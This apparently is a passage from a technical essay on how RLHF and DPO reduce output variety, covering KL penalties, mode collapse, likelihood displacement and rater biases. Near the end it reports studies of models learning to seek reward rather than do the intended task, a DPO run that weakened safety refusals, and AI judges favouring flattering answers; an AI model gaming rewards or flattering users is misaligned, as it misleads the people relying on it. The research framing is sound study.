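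Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, measured such head starts in Llama-2-7B, an early open model from Meta. They generated pairs of responses to the same prompt and calculated how the model divided its probability between the two. One response usually had nearly all of it, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length explain much of this, since longer responses generally have far lower probabilities.

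Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme result in which the policy disregards a minority's preference because the starting model was so lopsided. The KL penalty causes this collapse, which can happen at β = 1 even with a reward model that predicts votes perfectly. Suppose 80% of raters prefer B, but the starting model favours A by 99 to 1. The optimal policy still produces A 96% of the time, so here the majority loses out. Raheja and Pochhi use the same term for a different problem, where the developer removes the KL penalty and the policy always gives the top-scoring response.

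Lowering β to 0.1 would overcome that head start and make the policy produce B 99.99% of the time. This would replace the starting model's bias with an exaggerated version of the raters' preference. No single value of β avoids both problems for every pair of responses.

### Is collapse the correct answer?

Mode collapse is the concentration of probability on one or a few responses when several are equally good. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that it is often the correct solution to the stated objective, and would occur even with unlimited computing power and perfect data. Training moves the policy towards π*. Because developers use a small β, π* assigns nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring response, even when other good responses score only slightly lower. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one response about 10⁴³ times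 more likely than another. If the scores tie, π* preserves the ratios between the responses' starting probabilities, which are often extreme.

One objection is that training may not reach π*. Developers often stop early, which leaves the policy between the reference policy and the target. Xiao and colleagues reply that stopping early reduces the bias but can't eliminate it, because training still moves the policy toward a biased target.

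The training software may also optimise something other than the stated objective. Calculating the KL penalty exactly would require summing over every possible response, so the software estimates it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimate can be right on average and still push the policy in the wrong direction. In one common set-up, the penalty's average push is zero, so it has no systematic effect at any value of β. The version in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek popularised, in effect penalises a different divergence, token by token.

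When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems at β = 0.05, an estimator with the correct gradient beat GRPO's version by an average of 6% on maths tests and 19% on science questions. These results mean that a published β may not describe the penalty a model actually received. They don't show which version preserves more variety, because Shah and colleagues measured accuracy.

In an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, training ended far from the optimum. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave either answer the same reward if the format was correct. The optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s among the valid answers, yet all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured, but a run that settles on 2 has moved away from the optimum. Errors in training therefore made the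 collapse worse than the objective required.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by ten. The table above assumes that rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, and a developer who rescales them before training changes the amplification even if β stays the same.

Developers could use β = 1 to match the votes, but a penalty that strong also preserves bad responses. Suppose good responses beat bad ones 95% of the time, a score gap of 2.94, but the starting model produces a good one only 10% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy still gives a bad response 32% of the time. At β = 0.1, it practically never does. In simulations by GX-Chen and colleagues, a larger β likewise covered more of the good outputs but also produced more poor ones.

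The assumption about tied scores is most plausible for verifiable rewards, where every correct answer typically gets 1 and every incorrect one gets 0. Scores from a reward model rarely tie exactly, and a response with a slightly higher score may be slightly better. If it is, a developer who only wants the best answer has little reason to object when training favors that response.

Small gaps can also arise by chance. Slocum and colleagues argue that when a rater has no strong preference between two synonyms, the trained model would still choose one of them nearly every time. An exact tie is an exception, because it leaves the starting ratio unchanged. But if chance in the data turns a 50–50 preference into 55–45, a model that started with an even split will choose the favored word 88% of the time at β = 0.1, and practically always at β = 0.01.

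GX-Chen and colleagues therefore show that, at common settings, a policy trained perfectly on this objective would often lack variety. They don't show that the objective is the cause whenever a real model lacks variety.

### A tiny chance is still a chance

The formula for π* gives a response zero probability only if the starting model did. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The paper proves that if the starting model gives every response some probability, π* does too, so it cannot collapse to a single response.

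The proof is correct, but it doesn't give a useful minimum for B's probability. With the 60–40 vote and equal starting probabilities, B's probability at β = 0.01 is about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷. If eight billion people each asked the question a thousand times a day, B would appear about once every 140 years.

### Changing the direction of the divergence

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence. The forward KL divergence swaps the two distributions, so it averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. A common rule of thumb is that minimising reverse KL makes a distribution concentrate on one peak of its target, while minimising forward KL makes it cover all of them. This suggests that switching to a forward KL penalty would be an easy way to preserve variety.

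GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the rule comes from cases where the distribution is too simple to match its target. If the target has two peaks and we fit it with a single bell curve, the curve must either cover one peak or stretch across both. A distribution flexible enough to have two peaks can match the target exactly, and then both divergences are zero.

Switching the penalty also changes the target itself. As long as the starting model can produce a response with the highest reward, the new optimum is

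π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. In the 60–40 example with an even start, A gets 89% at β = 0.1 instead of 98.3%. The policy becomes concentrated more slowly as β falls, but it still does, and at β = 0.01 A gets 98.8%. Tied responses have the same denominator, so a ten-to-one head start remains ten to one.

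Others still see the divergence as a large part of the problem. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that alternatives to reverse KL are a neglected way to protect variety when training with verifiable rewards. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of variety to the way reinforcement learning approaches its target. As the derivation above shows, maximising the usual objective amounts to minimising the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π*). A policy that can't match π* exactly may then concentrate on some of its peaks and neglect others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes the same criticism of FlowRL, which still minimises reverse KL although its target is designed to preserve variety.

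Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate two divergences. The penalty compares the policy with the reference policy and helps determine the target. The divergence that concerns Kruszewski and colleagues compares the policy with the target and affects which parts of the target an imperfect policy misses. Their target removes incorrect answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones, and they use a family of divergences to control how much of it the model covers. On a theorem-proving benchmark in the proof language Lean, their method achieved better coverage than all earlier methods. But their target preserves the starting ratios, as the tied-reward optimum does. If the starting model favoured one correct proof over another by ten to one, a model that matched the target perfectly would too.

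### Missing the target, or reaching a narrow one

More data can help a model match its target distribution, but it can't fix a target that is too narrow. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested the effect of data with supervised fine-tuning, where the target is the distribution of human answers. They trained four small models on responses to three large social surveys and measured how often two independent answers to the same question matched. Before this training, answers from three of the models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers in the survey data. With enough examples, all four models came close to the human rate.

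Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model's matching rate can't differ from its target's by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. As that divergence shrinks, the model's variety must therefore approach the target's, whether that is high or low.

Suppose 60% of people would answer A and 40% would answer B, and they would vote the same way when comparing the two. Training on more of their answers brings a supervised model closer to producing A 60% of the time. Training on more of their comparisons brings an RLHF policy closer to producing A 98.3% of the time, if β = 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. Two independent answers from the supervised model would match 52% of the time, and two from the RLHF policy about 97% of the time. The RLHF policy's result comes from its objective, not from poor training, so only a different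 objective would change it.

### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety. That can't be quite right as it stands, because without a penalty the best policy always gives the top-scoring response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the cause in reward maximisation, which the paper describes the KL penalty as merely opposing. The analysis by Slocum and colleagues is more useful as an explanation of why the penalty opposes it so poorly. A single β controls two different things:

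KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, −Σ π(y) ln π(y), which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, −Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y), which is higher when the policy produces text to which the starting model assigns low probability. In the earlier example of a policy that moved from an even split to 80–20, the cross-entropy is 0.693 and the entropy is 0.500. Their difference, 0.193, is the KL divergence.

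Subtracting the penalty therefore discourages unlikely text and rewards variety, both with weight β. A developer who lowers β so that the ratings have more influence also reduces the reward for variety. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy its own weight, α:

E[r(y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

The same derivation as before gives the optimum:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

When α = β, this is ordinary RLHF. A larger α weakens both the amplification of votes and the head starts, as these figures for β = 0.1 show:

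| Entropy weight α | A's share after a 60–40 vote, even start | A ten-to-one head start between tied responses becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 98.3% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 60% | 1.3 to 1 |

The effect resembles raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities of each next token separately, so one strange token can spoil the rest of the response. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over whole responses without changing their ranking. Developers can apply it to a fixed set of comparisons with a small change to the DPO loss.

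Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023, using Anthropic's preference data. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three variety measures, and Soft Preference Learning achieved a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling on all nine pairs. On six, it also beat DPO with sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens. When prompted for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept reusing the same doctor's name. Raising its temperature to 1.4 produced more variety but also strings of non-words, whereas Soft Preference Learning with α at twice β produced varied and mostly fluent stories. AI judges supplied several of the quality and variety scores, so those scores don't directly measure what people would prefer.

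In a second experiment, a Mistral model had up to 128 attempts at each maths problem. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely method helps. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% at 128 attempts and matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84. On multiple-choice tests, models trained with a higher α were less overconfident.

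The best results came from values of α between those for ordinary RLHF and full proportionality. Quality fell when α was too high because, in the formula, a large α flattens the starting model's preferences, including its preference for sensible text over nonsense. Xiao and colleagues saw an extreme version of this problem when they removed the reference policy from the penalty and kept only an entropy term with weight 1. In theory, the policy then matches the raters' votes exactly, but their small OPT-1.3B model had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of about 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF.

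They recovered by applying the entropy term only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model. The divergence between the trained model's probabilities and the reward model's preferences, measured on pairs of responses, then fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so both models' probabilities were still some way from matching the preferences. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the split between entropy and cross-entropy to reduce variety instead, lowering the entropy weight to make a model's output more concentrated.

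### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead of the penalty. Two responses are equally likely under π* whenever they have the same value of

r(y) + β ln π_ref(y)

Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), makes this value equal for all good responses. In each batch of generated responses, the developer treats those above some reward threshold as good and finds the one that the starting model considers most likely. This response, z, is the anchor. Every good response y then receives the reward

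r(z) + β (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

and the rest keep their original rewards. If two good responses tie and one has a ten-to-one head start, the rarer one gets a bonus of β ln 10, which is 0.23 at β = 0.1. In the formula for π*, this multiplies its probability by exp(0.23/0.1) = 10 and cancels the head start exactly.

In the task of choosing 1 or 2, many of the MARA runs learned to give each answer about half the time while still using the correct format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on real user prompts with a learned reward model. They then had it answer each of a set of test prompts ten times, used a second reward model to score the answers and counted how many were meaningfully different:

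| Training | Score from the second reward model | Different answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, another standard method | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The counts have standard errors of about 0.25, so the reverse KL version is not clearly more varied than the standard methods. On a measure based on the meaning of the answers, every trained model, including both MARA versions, was less varied than the untrained one.

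MARA also discards score differences between responses above the threshold. If A and B are both above it, the target gives them equal probability, even if raters preferred A by 60 to 40. Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 would nearly preserve that split. MARA is better suited to cases where small score differences are meaningless, such as the choice between two correct answers, than to cases where they reflect how many people want each response.

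The target gives each good response an equal share of probability, so an idea with twenty good phrasings gets twenty times as much probability as an idea with only one. A test on drug design suggests that this matters in practice. Limited to 10,000 evaluations, MARA found an average of 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules on one task, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but its molecules were no more varied in structure.

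The method also depends heavily on accurate rewards. It cancels the starting model's preferences only among responses that score well, so an unlikely response that is mistakenly given a high score also gets a large bonus.

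## How each update raises some responses and lowers others

The target distribution π* depends only on the rewards, the starting model and β. In practice, training moves towards it through thousands of small updates, each computed from a limited batch of responses, and often stops before reaching it. These updates can favour one of two equally good responses, make a preferred response less likely, and spread habits that no rater judged.

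### One step of a policy gradient

PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's weights to make each sampled response more or less likely. The direction and size of the change depend on the response's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline that estimates the average reward for that prompt. PPO usually trains a second network, called a critic, to predict this average, while GRPO uses the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely.

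Suppose the policy produces responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The mean reward is 0.8, so the advantages are +0.2, +0.2 and −0.8.

A language model computes probabilities from logits, which are unrestricted numbers. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. To keep the example simple, give each whole response its own logit. The average change in a logit is then proportional to the response's probability times its advantage:

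- A: 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10
- B: 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.06
- C: 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16

A and B are equally good, but A gains more because the policy samples it more often. If we apply exactly these changes, the probabilities become about 53%, 31% and 16%. B's probability has also risen, but the ratio of A's probability to B's has grown from 1.67 to 1.73.

A's lead over B, the other good response, keeps growing as long as training is still lowering the probability of C, the bad one. With small steps and no KL penalty, A leads B by about 3.75 to 1 when C has fallen to 1%, and by about 9.5 to 1 at 0.1%. Without C, both advantages would be zero and the exact update would not change the probability of A or B.

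Even the best response can rise slowly if it is rare. Suppose a mediocre response has probability 0.5 and reward 0.8, an excellent one has probability 0.05 and reward 1, and everything else scores 0. The mean reward is 0.45, so the mediocre response's logit rises by 0.175 and the excellent one's by only 0.0275. The excellent response can't catch up until the mean reward is close to 0.8, and by then the policy may hardly ever sample it.

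### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha, Elango and Liu build on this feedback loop in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. Their theorem treats training as a continuous process and gives the rate at which the log-ratio of two outcomes changes:

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Here a is the advantage, so this is the softmax step above with very small steps. The paper's abstract describes a different rule, in which the log-ratio changes according to the difference in rewards. That rule would hold if each logit changed by the advantage without multiplying it by the probability, as in an idealised method called the natural policy gradient.

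The two update rules treat tied responses differently. If the log-ratio of two responses changes at a rate equal to their reward difference, the tied responses A and B keep their five-to-three ratio throughout training. After time t, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(t × r(y)), which is the closed-form optimum with β = 1/t. Under the ordinary softmax update, the ratio shifts further toward the more common response. The previous section showed that tied responses keep their original ratio at the optimum, but this need not hold before training reaches it.

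The equation from Sinha and colleagues supports the claim that each response's update is scaled by how likely the model already is to give that response. It doesn't support their stronger conclusion that collapse is unavoidable, even with equal rewards and whatever the KL penalty. When every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. The theorem also covers only the objective of maximising average reward, and a KL penalty changes that objective. The penalty's pull towards the reference policy grows as the policy moves away from it, and balances the effect of the reward at π*. The scaling helps explain why the models that GX-Chen and colleagues trained to pick 1 or 2 usually settled on the number they already favoured, although sampling errors also played a part.

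The same pattern makes a model's earlier training matter more. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, uses rich-get-richer dynamics to illustrate how a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning affect the result.

### Inverse probability scaling

The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability. The average change in a logit is then

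r_i − p_i × (sum of all the rewards)

In the example, the rewards sum to 2, so A's logit doesn't change, B's rises by 0.4 and C's falls by 0.4. Training stops when probabilities are proportional to rewards, which in this case is half A, half B and no C.

The software estimates each outcome's probability from the group of responses that GRPO already samples. If 8 of 16 samples reach outcome A, it divides their rewards by 0.5. A floor on the estimated frequency prevents very rare outcomes from receiving extremely large rewards.

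The most relevant test used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid answers, all of them listed. One task asks for causal graphs that fit given experimental results. The table shows the share of valid answers each trained model found. All three training methods included a KL penalty for diverging from the original model.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D reconstruction | Boolean programs |
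|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

With the two standard methods, drawing more samples soon stopped producing new answers. In a drug-design test with 10,000 evaluations, scaling found 7,371 distinct molecules above the lower of two quality thresholds, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established method. Above the higher threshold, scaling found 1,580, compared with 418. But scaling is sensitive to its settings. On the causal task, it found 17.6% of the answers with groups of four and 37% to 42% with groups of 64, depending on the floor.

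None of these tests used human ratings, and the method would be awkward to apply to them. Making probabilities proportional to reward requires a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Adding 1 to every reward in the example leaves all comparisons between responses unchanged, but it moves the endpoint from 50/50/0 to 40/40/20. The method also has to count repeated outcomes. Two long answers almost never match word for word, so every answer in a group would have the same frequency, and dividing by that frequency would favour none of them. A developer would first have to group answers by meaning.

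Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, change the baseline instead. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. If the baseline is always reset to the latest reward, "wedding" exceeds it again after every "party", and the logit for "wedding" grows without limit. They compare each reward with a prediction for that word, so the updates stop once the prediction is accurate. The probability of "wedding" then settles at about 63%. In a test on a tiny transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma, the model avoided a single fixed strategy but gave inconsistent results and seemed to drift towards choosing at random. Turner later came to think that RLHF contributed less to mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

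### The DPO gradient

DPO has no sampling step and no baseline. Its loss for one comparison is −ln σ(d), where d is the score gap between the preferred response w and the rejected response l:

d = β [ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))]

The derivative of −ln σ(d) with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)), and the reference probabilities are constants. A step that reduces the loss therefore moves the weights in the direction

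β (1 − σ(d)) × [∇ ln π(w) − ∇ ln π(l)]

where ∇ ln π(w) is the change in weights that raises w's log-probability fastest. The bracket pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. The factor in front measures how wrong the model still is. It starts at β/2, because d is zero before training, and falls to β/10 once the model gives the preferred response a 90% chance of winning.

The loss doesn't require the preferred response to become more likely. Suppose both responses start at 2%, and training lowers the preferred one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The gap is then β ln 10, the same as if the preferred response had risen to 20% and the rejected one had stayed at 2%. In the first case, 2.9 percentage points of probability have moved to responses outside the comparison, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones.

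If each response had its own logit, a small step would raise w's logit, lower l's by the same amount and leave the others alone, so w's probability would always rise. It can fall in real models because all responses share the same weights and each response is a long chain of tokens.

### Why preferred responses can become less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of a preferred response. In the paper's simplest experiment, the researchers trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. The model represents "No" and "Never" similarly, so much of the upward push on one cancels the downward push on the other. The remaining push comes from the difference between the two representations, and it can happen to raise the probability of a word with the opposite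 meaning.

"Unintentional Unalignment" reports the same problem in safety training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated pairs of responses to unsafe requests, and in most pairs both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the model refuse more, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations greatly reduced the drop. Better raters would not have fixed this, because the labels on those pairs could already be accurate.

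Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, also from 2024, describes a further cause, the squeezing effect. Two responses may share their first few words, but after they diverge, DPO only pushes down on the rejected one's tokens. Suppose that at one such position the model assigns 70% to the most likely token, 25% to a reasonable alternative and 5% to the rejected token. Lowering the log-probability of the rejected token changes the three logits in proportion to +0.70, +0.25 and −0.95. If the logits change by exactly those amounts, the probabilities become about 81%, 18% and 1%. The alternative loses more percentage points than the rejected token, even though it wasn't the token being pushed down, and the most likely token gains all the probability the other two lose.

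Because contexts share weights, this effect can spread to similar ones, including those in the preferred response. Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response while training small open models with DPO. With enough training, preferred responses and rephrasings of them became less likely along with the rejected ones, while the model's own most likely text became more likely. The effect is strongest when the rejected response was already improbable, as responses written by a different model often are. They propose running SFT on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one starts out more likely.

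The loss is also imbalanced when measured against probabilities instead of log-probabilities, because the slope of ln p is 1/p. If the preferred response is at 1% and the rejected one at 0.1%, the loss is ten times more sensitive to a small change in the rejected one's probability. In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 paper, Ma and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker results compared with RLHF to gradient imbalance. They reweight the gradient to correct it and report better results than with ordinary DPO. This kind of imbalance explains why DPO is better at suppressing responses than at promoting them, but not where the lost probability goes, which is the more worrying question in the refusal experiment.

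An update that makes both the preferred and the rejected response less likely may still improve the model, because the preferred response in an old dataset may be worse than what the model would now write by default. The outcome depends on which responses become more likely instead, and a fixed dataset contains no ratings of those.

### The model's own samples and fixed data

Policy-gradient training includes feedback on the responses the policy currently generates. If "Yes" becomes too likely, the policy soon generates it, the reward model scores it, and the next update can lower its probability. The KL penalty also applies to these new responses. DPO compares the policy with the reference policy only on the responses in its dataset, so the probabilities of other responses can shift without a direct penalty.

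Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, work out a similar contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning. They model a policy as a mixture of an old behaviour, with weight w, and a new one, with weight 1 − w. If the two never produce the same output, SFT on examples of only the new behaviour adds a term to the loss equal to

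ln(1/(1 − w))

This is 0.69 when w = 0.5, 0.11 when w = 0.1, and zero when w = 0. The best solution is therefore w = 0, which drops the old behaviour entirely, even if the model performs it perfectly, because the examples give no reason to keep it. In the analysis, reinforcement learning uses the model's own samples to approach a target that gives the old behaviour a share α, and it ends with w = α.

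Part of that advantage comes from the set-up, since the target for reinforcement learning includes the old behaviour and the SFT data does not. If a developer makes old examples a fifth of the SFT data, the model keeps the old behaviour a fifth of the time. Training a model on its own samples doesn't guarantee that it keeps the old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that TTT-Discover, a recent method that strongly favours high rewards, can collapse onto the higher-reward behaviour if the penalty for leaving the reference policy is too weak. Their analysis doesn't cover DPO.

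Training on a model's own samples can reinforce only responses that the model already produces at least occasionally. *Select and Improve* (2026) studies this limit in models trained to reason. In that study, reinforcement learning could match different problems to different strategies that the model had seen in pretraining, and picking the right strategy sometimes mattered more than getting better at carrying it out. Training on fixed data can introduce responses that the model never generates itself, including ones that raters would have scored highly.

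Current practice mixes the two. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern post-training as many rounds in which the model writes new responses, a reward model or AI judge scores them, and the developer trains on the results with DPO, PPO or rejection sampling. Because each round uses new responses, the scorer can catch those that gained probability by accident in the previous round. Such accidental gains can still happen within a round. In the refusal experiment, DPO moved probability to harmful answers even though the model had written its own training pairs.

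### How traits nobody rated spread

An update reinforces everything about a response, including features that had nothing to do with its score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known video game example. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

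Suppose a language model answers some maths questions and half of its responses are correct. Numbered lists appear in 60% of the correct responses, compared with 20% of the incorrect ones, so 40% of all responses use them. The scorer checks only the answer, giving 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. Responses with lists therefore score 0.75 on average, and those without score 0.33.

If log-ratios follow reward differences, the share T of responses with a trait changes at the rate

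T (1 − T) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

which for lists is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.42, or about 0.10. As the model stops making mistakes, the two averages converge and the spread slows down. Lists end up in 60% of responses, and nothing pushes them back to 40%. Under the ordinary softmax update they would pass 60%, because correct answers with lists start out commoner than correct answers without them. Biologists use the same calculation, known as the Price equation, for traits under natural selection.

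If a trait becomes more common during preference fine-tuning, that is weak evidence that raters liked it, because they may have liked something that tended to come with it. A developer can tell these cases apart by comparing scores for responses that differ only in the trait.

Traits can also spread from one kind of prompt to another, because the model uses the same weights for both. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. The trained models also improved on independent benchmarks.

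Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is an attempt to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which its experiments support across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. One prediction is that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments over habits that work in only one.

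Simple arithmetic shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose each update multiplies a strategy's odds by 1.01 if the strategy earned the reward. In 1,000 updates on a single environment, a narrow habit and a general strategy that both work there gain equally, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the same updates are spread over 100 environments, each narrow habit gets 10 updates, which raise its odds by about 10%. The general strategy gets all 1,000, which multiply its odds by about 21,000, so it can become the more common one even if it started out a thousand times rarer. This assumes that the general strategy earns rewards equally well everywhere, and that practice in one environment strengthens it fully in the others.

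*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model in which the general strategy is to reason about how to get reward. If that reasoning starts out rarer, a large enough increase in training variety still makes it dominant. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line when initial rarity and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales. Real training is already extremely varied. Lambert estimates that current reinforcement learning for AI agents uses around a million environments. Evidence on whether models learn to seek reward is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that the tendency grew over a training run of OpenAI's o3, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

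## Rater habits that training amplifies: familiar wording, length and agreement

Some traits spread in training because raters like them, whether or not they improve a response. A rater bias is a systematic preference for a feature, such as length, that remains when the responses are equally good. Suppose two answers are equally good but only one uses a list. If 55 of 100 raters choose the one with the list, the fitted score gap is ln(55/45), or 0.20, and training then amplifies this gap.

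Collecting more votes averages out noise but not bias. If raters chose between the two answers at random, the gap would approach zero as votes accumulated, but with a bias it approaches 0.20. Reward-model error is a separate problem, in which the reward model scores lists higher than the raters would because it has generalised badly from their choices. A better reward model would fix that error, but it would also reproduce the raters' bias more faithfully.

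A longer answer may be padded, or it may cover something that the shorter one left out. Telling such cases apart requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the raters' choices, and every available measure is imperfect.

### Familiar wording

People may prefer text that resembles what they have read before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after a prompting technique for recovering variety, call this typicality bias. They cite psychological research which suggests that people like familiar things more and find easily processed text more truthful. Since a language model gives conventional wording a high probability, they use its log-probability to measure typicality:

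r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the quality of the response and α is the strength of the bias. If we put this reward into the formula for the optimal policy π*, the bias contributes a factor of exp(α ln π_ref(y)/β), which equals π_ref(y)^(α/β). The formula already contains π_ref(y) once, so the result is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Suppose three jokes are equally good and the starting model tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Without typicality bias, they get equal rewards and the optimal policy keeps these shares. If α equals β, the power is 2, so each share is squared and divided by the sum of the squares, which gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. If one joke starts out ten times as likely as another equally good one, it becomes a hundred times as likely.

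So typicality bias would reduce variety more than the objective alone does. If raters prefer typical text, equally good responses no longer get equal rewards, and the highest reward always goes to the response the model was already most likely to write.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The more typical response in each pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did, with an uncertainty of 0.07 in each case. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an α of 0.57 gives a response a 64% chance of being rated more helpful than its rival if its tokens are on average 2.7 times as likely.

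Even where two responses were equally correct, the more typical one may have been clearer or better organised, which would be a good reason to rate it as more helpful. The test also covers only ratings, so it doesn't show how much of a trained model's loss of variety comes from this bias.

The fitted value of 0.57 doesn't fit the formula, because it was estimated from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. At β = 0.1, it would give a power of 6.7 and leave the three jokes at about 97%, 3% and 0.2%. But it would also imply, unrealistically, that raters practically never choose the longer of two answers, because every extra token makes a response less probable. If each token has a log-probability of −1 on average, a 200-token answer has a log-probability 100 lower than a 100-token answer, so its reward would be 57 lower.

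If raters respond to the average per token instead, the power for responses of L tokens is 1 + α/(βL). At β = 0.1 and α = 0.57, the power is 6.7 for a one-token answer, 1.57 for ten tokens and 1.03 for 200. In the earlier example of two 100-token responses, the per-token bias would raise the head start only from 130 to one to about 170 to one. In that case, typicality bias could sharply narrow the range of one-word answers, such as the name of a US state, but would add little to the head starts that long answers already have.

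### Length, lists and flattery

Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, but this doesn't prove that raters like length for its own sake. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of people and reward models on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery, by which they mean excessive agreement with the user. A language model rewrote each response to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and four open reward models scored them.

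People chose the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, but the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models scored it higher in 47.5%. The reward models scored the version with more structured formatting higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, and the reward models scored it higher slightly less often than that. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time.

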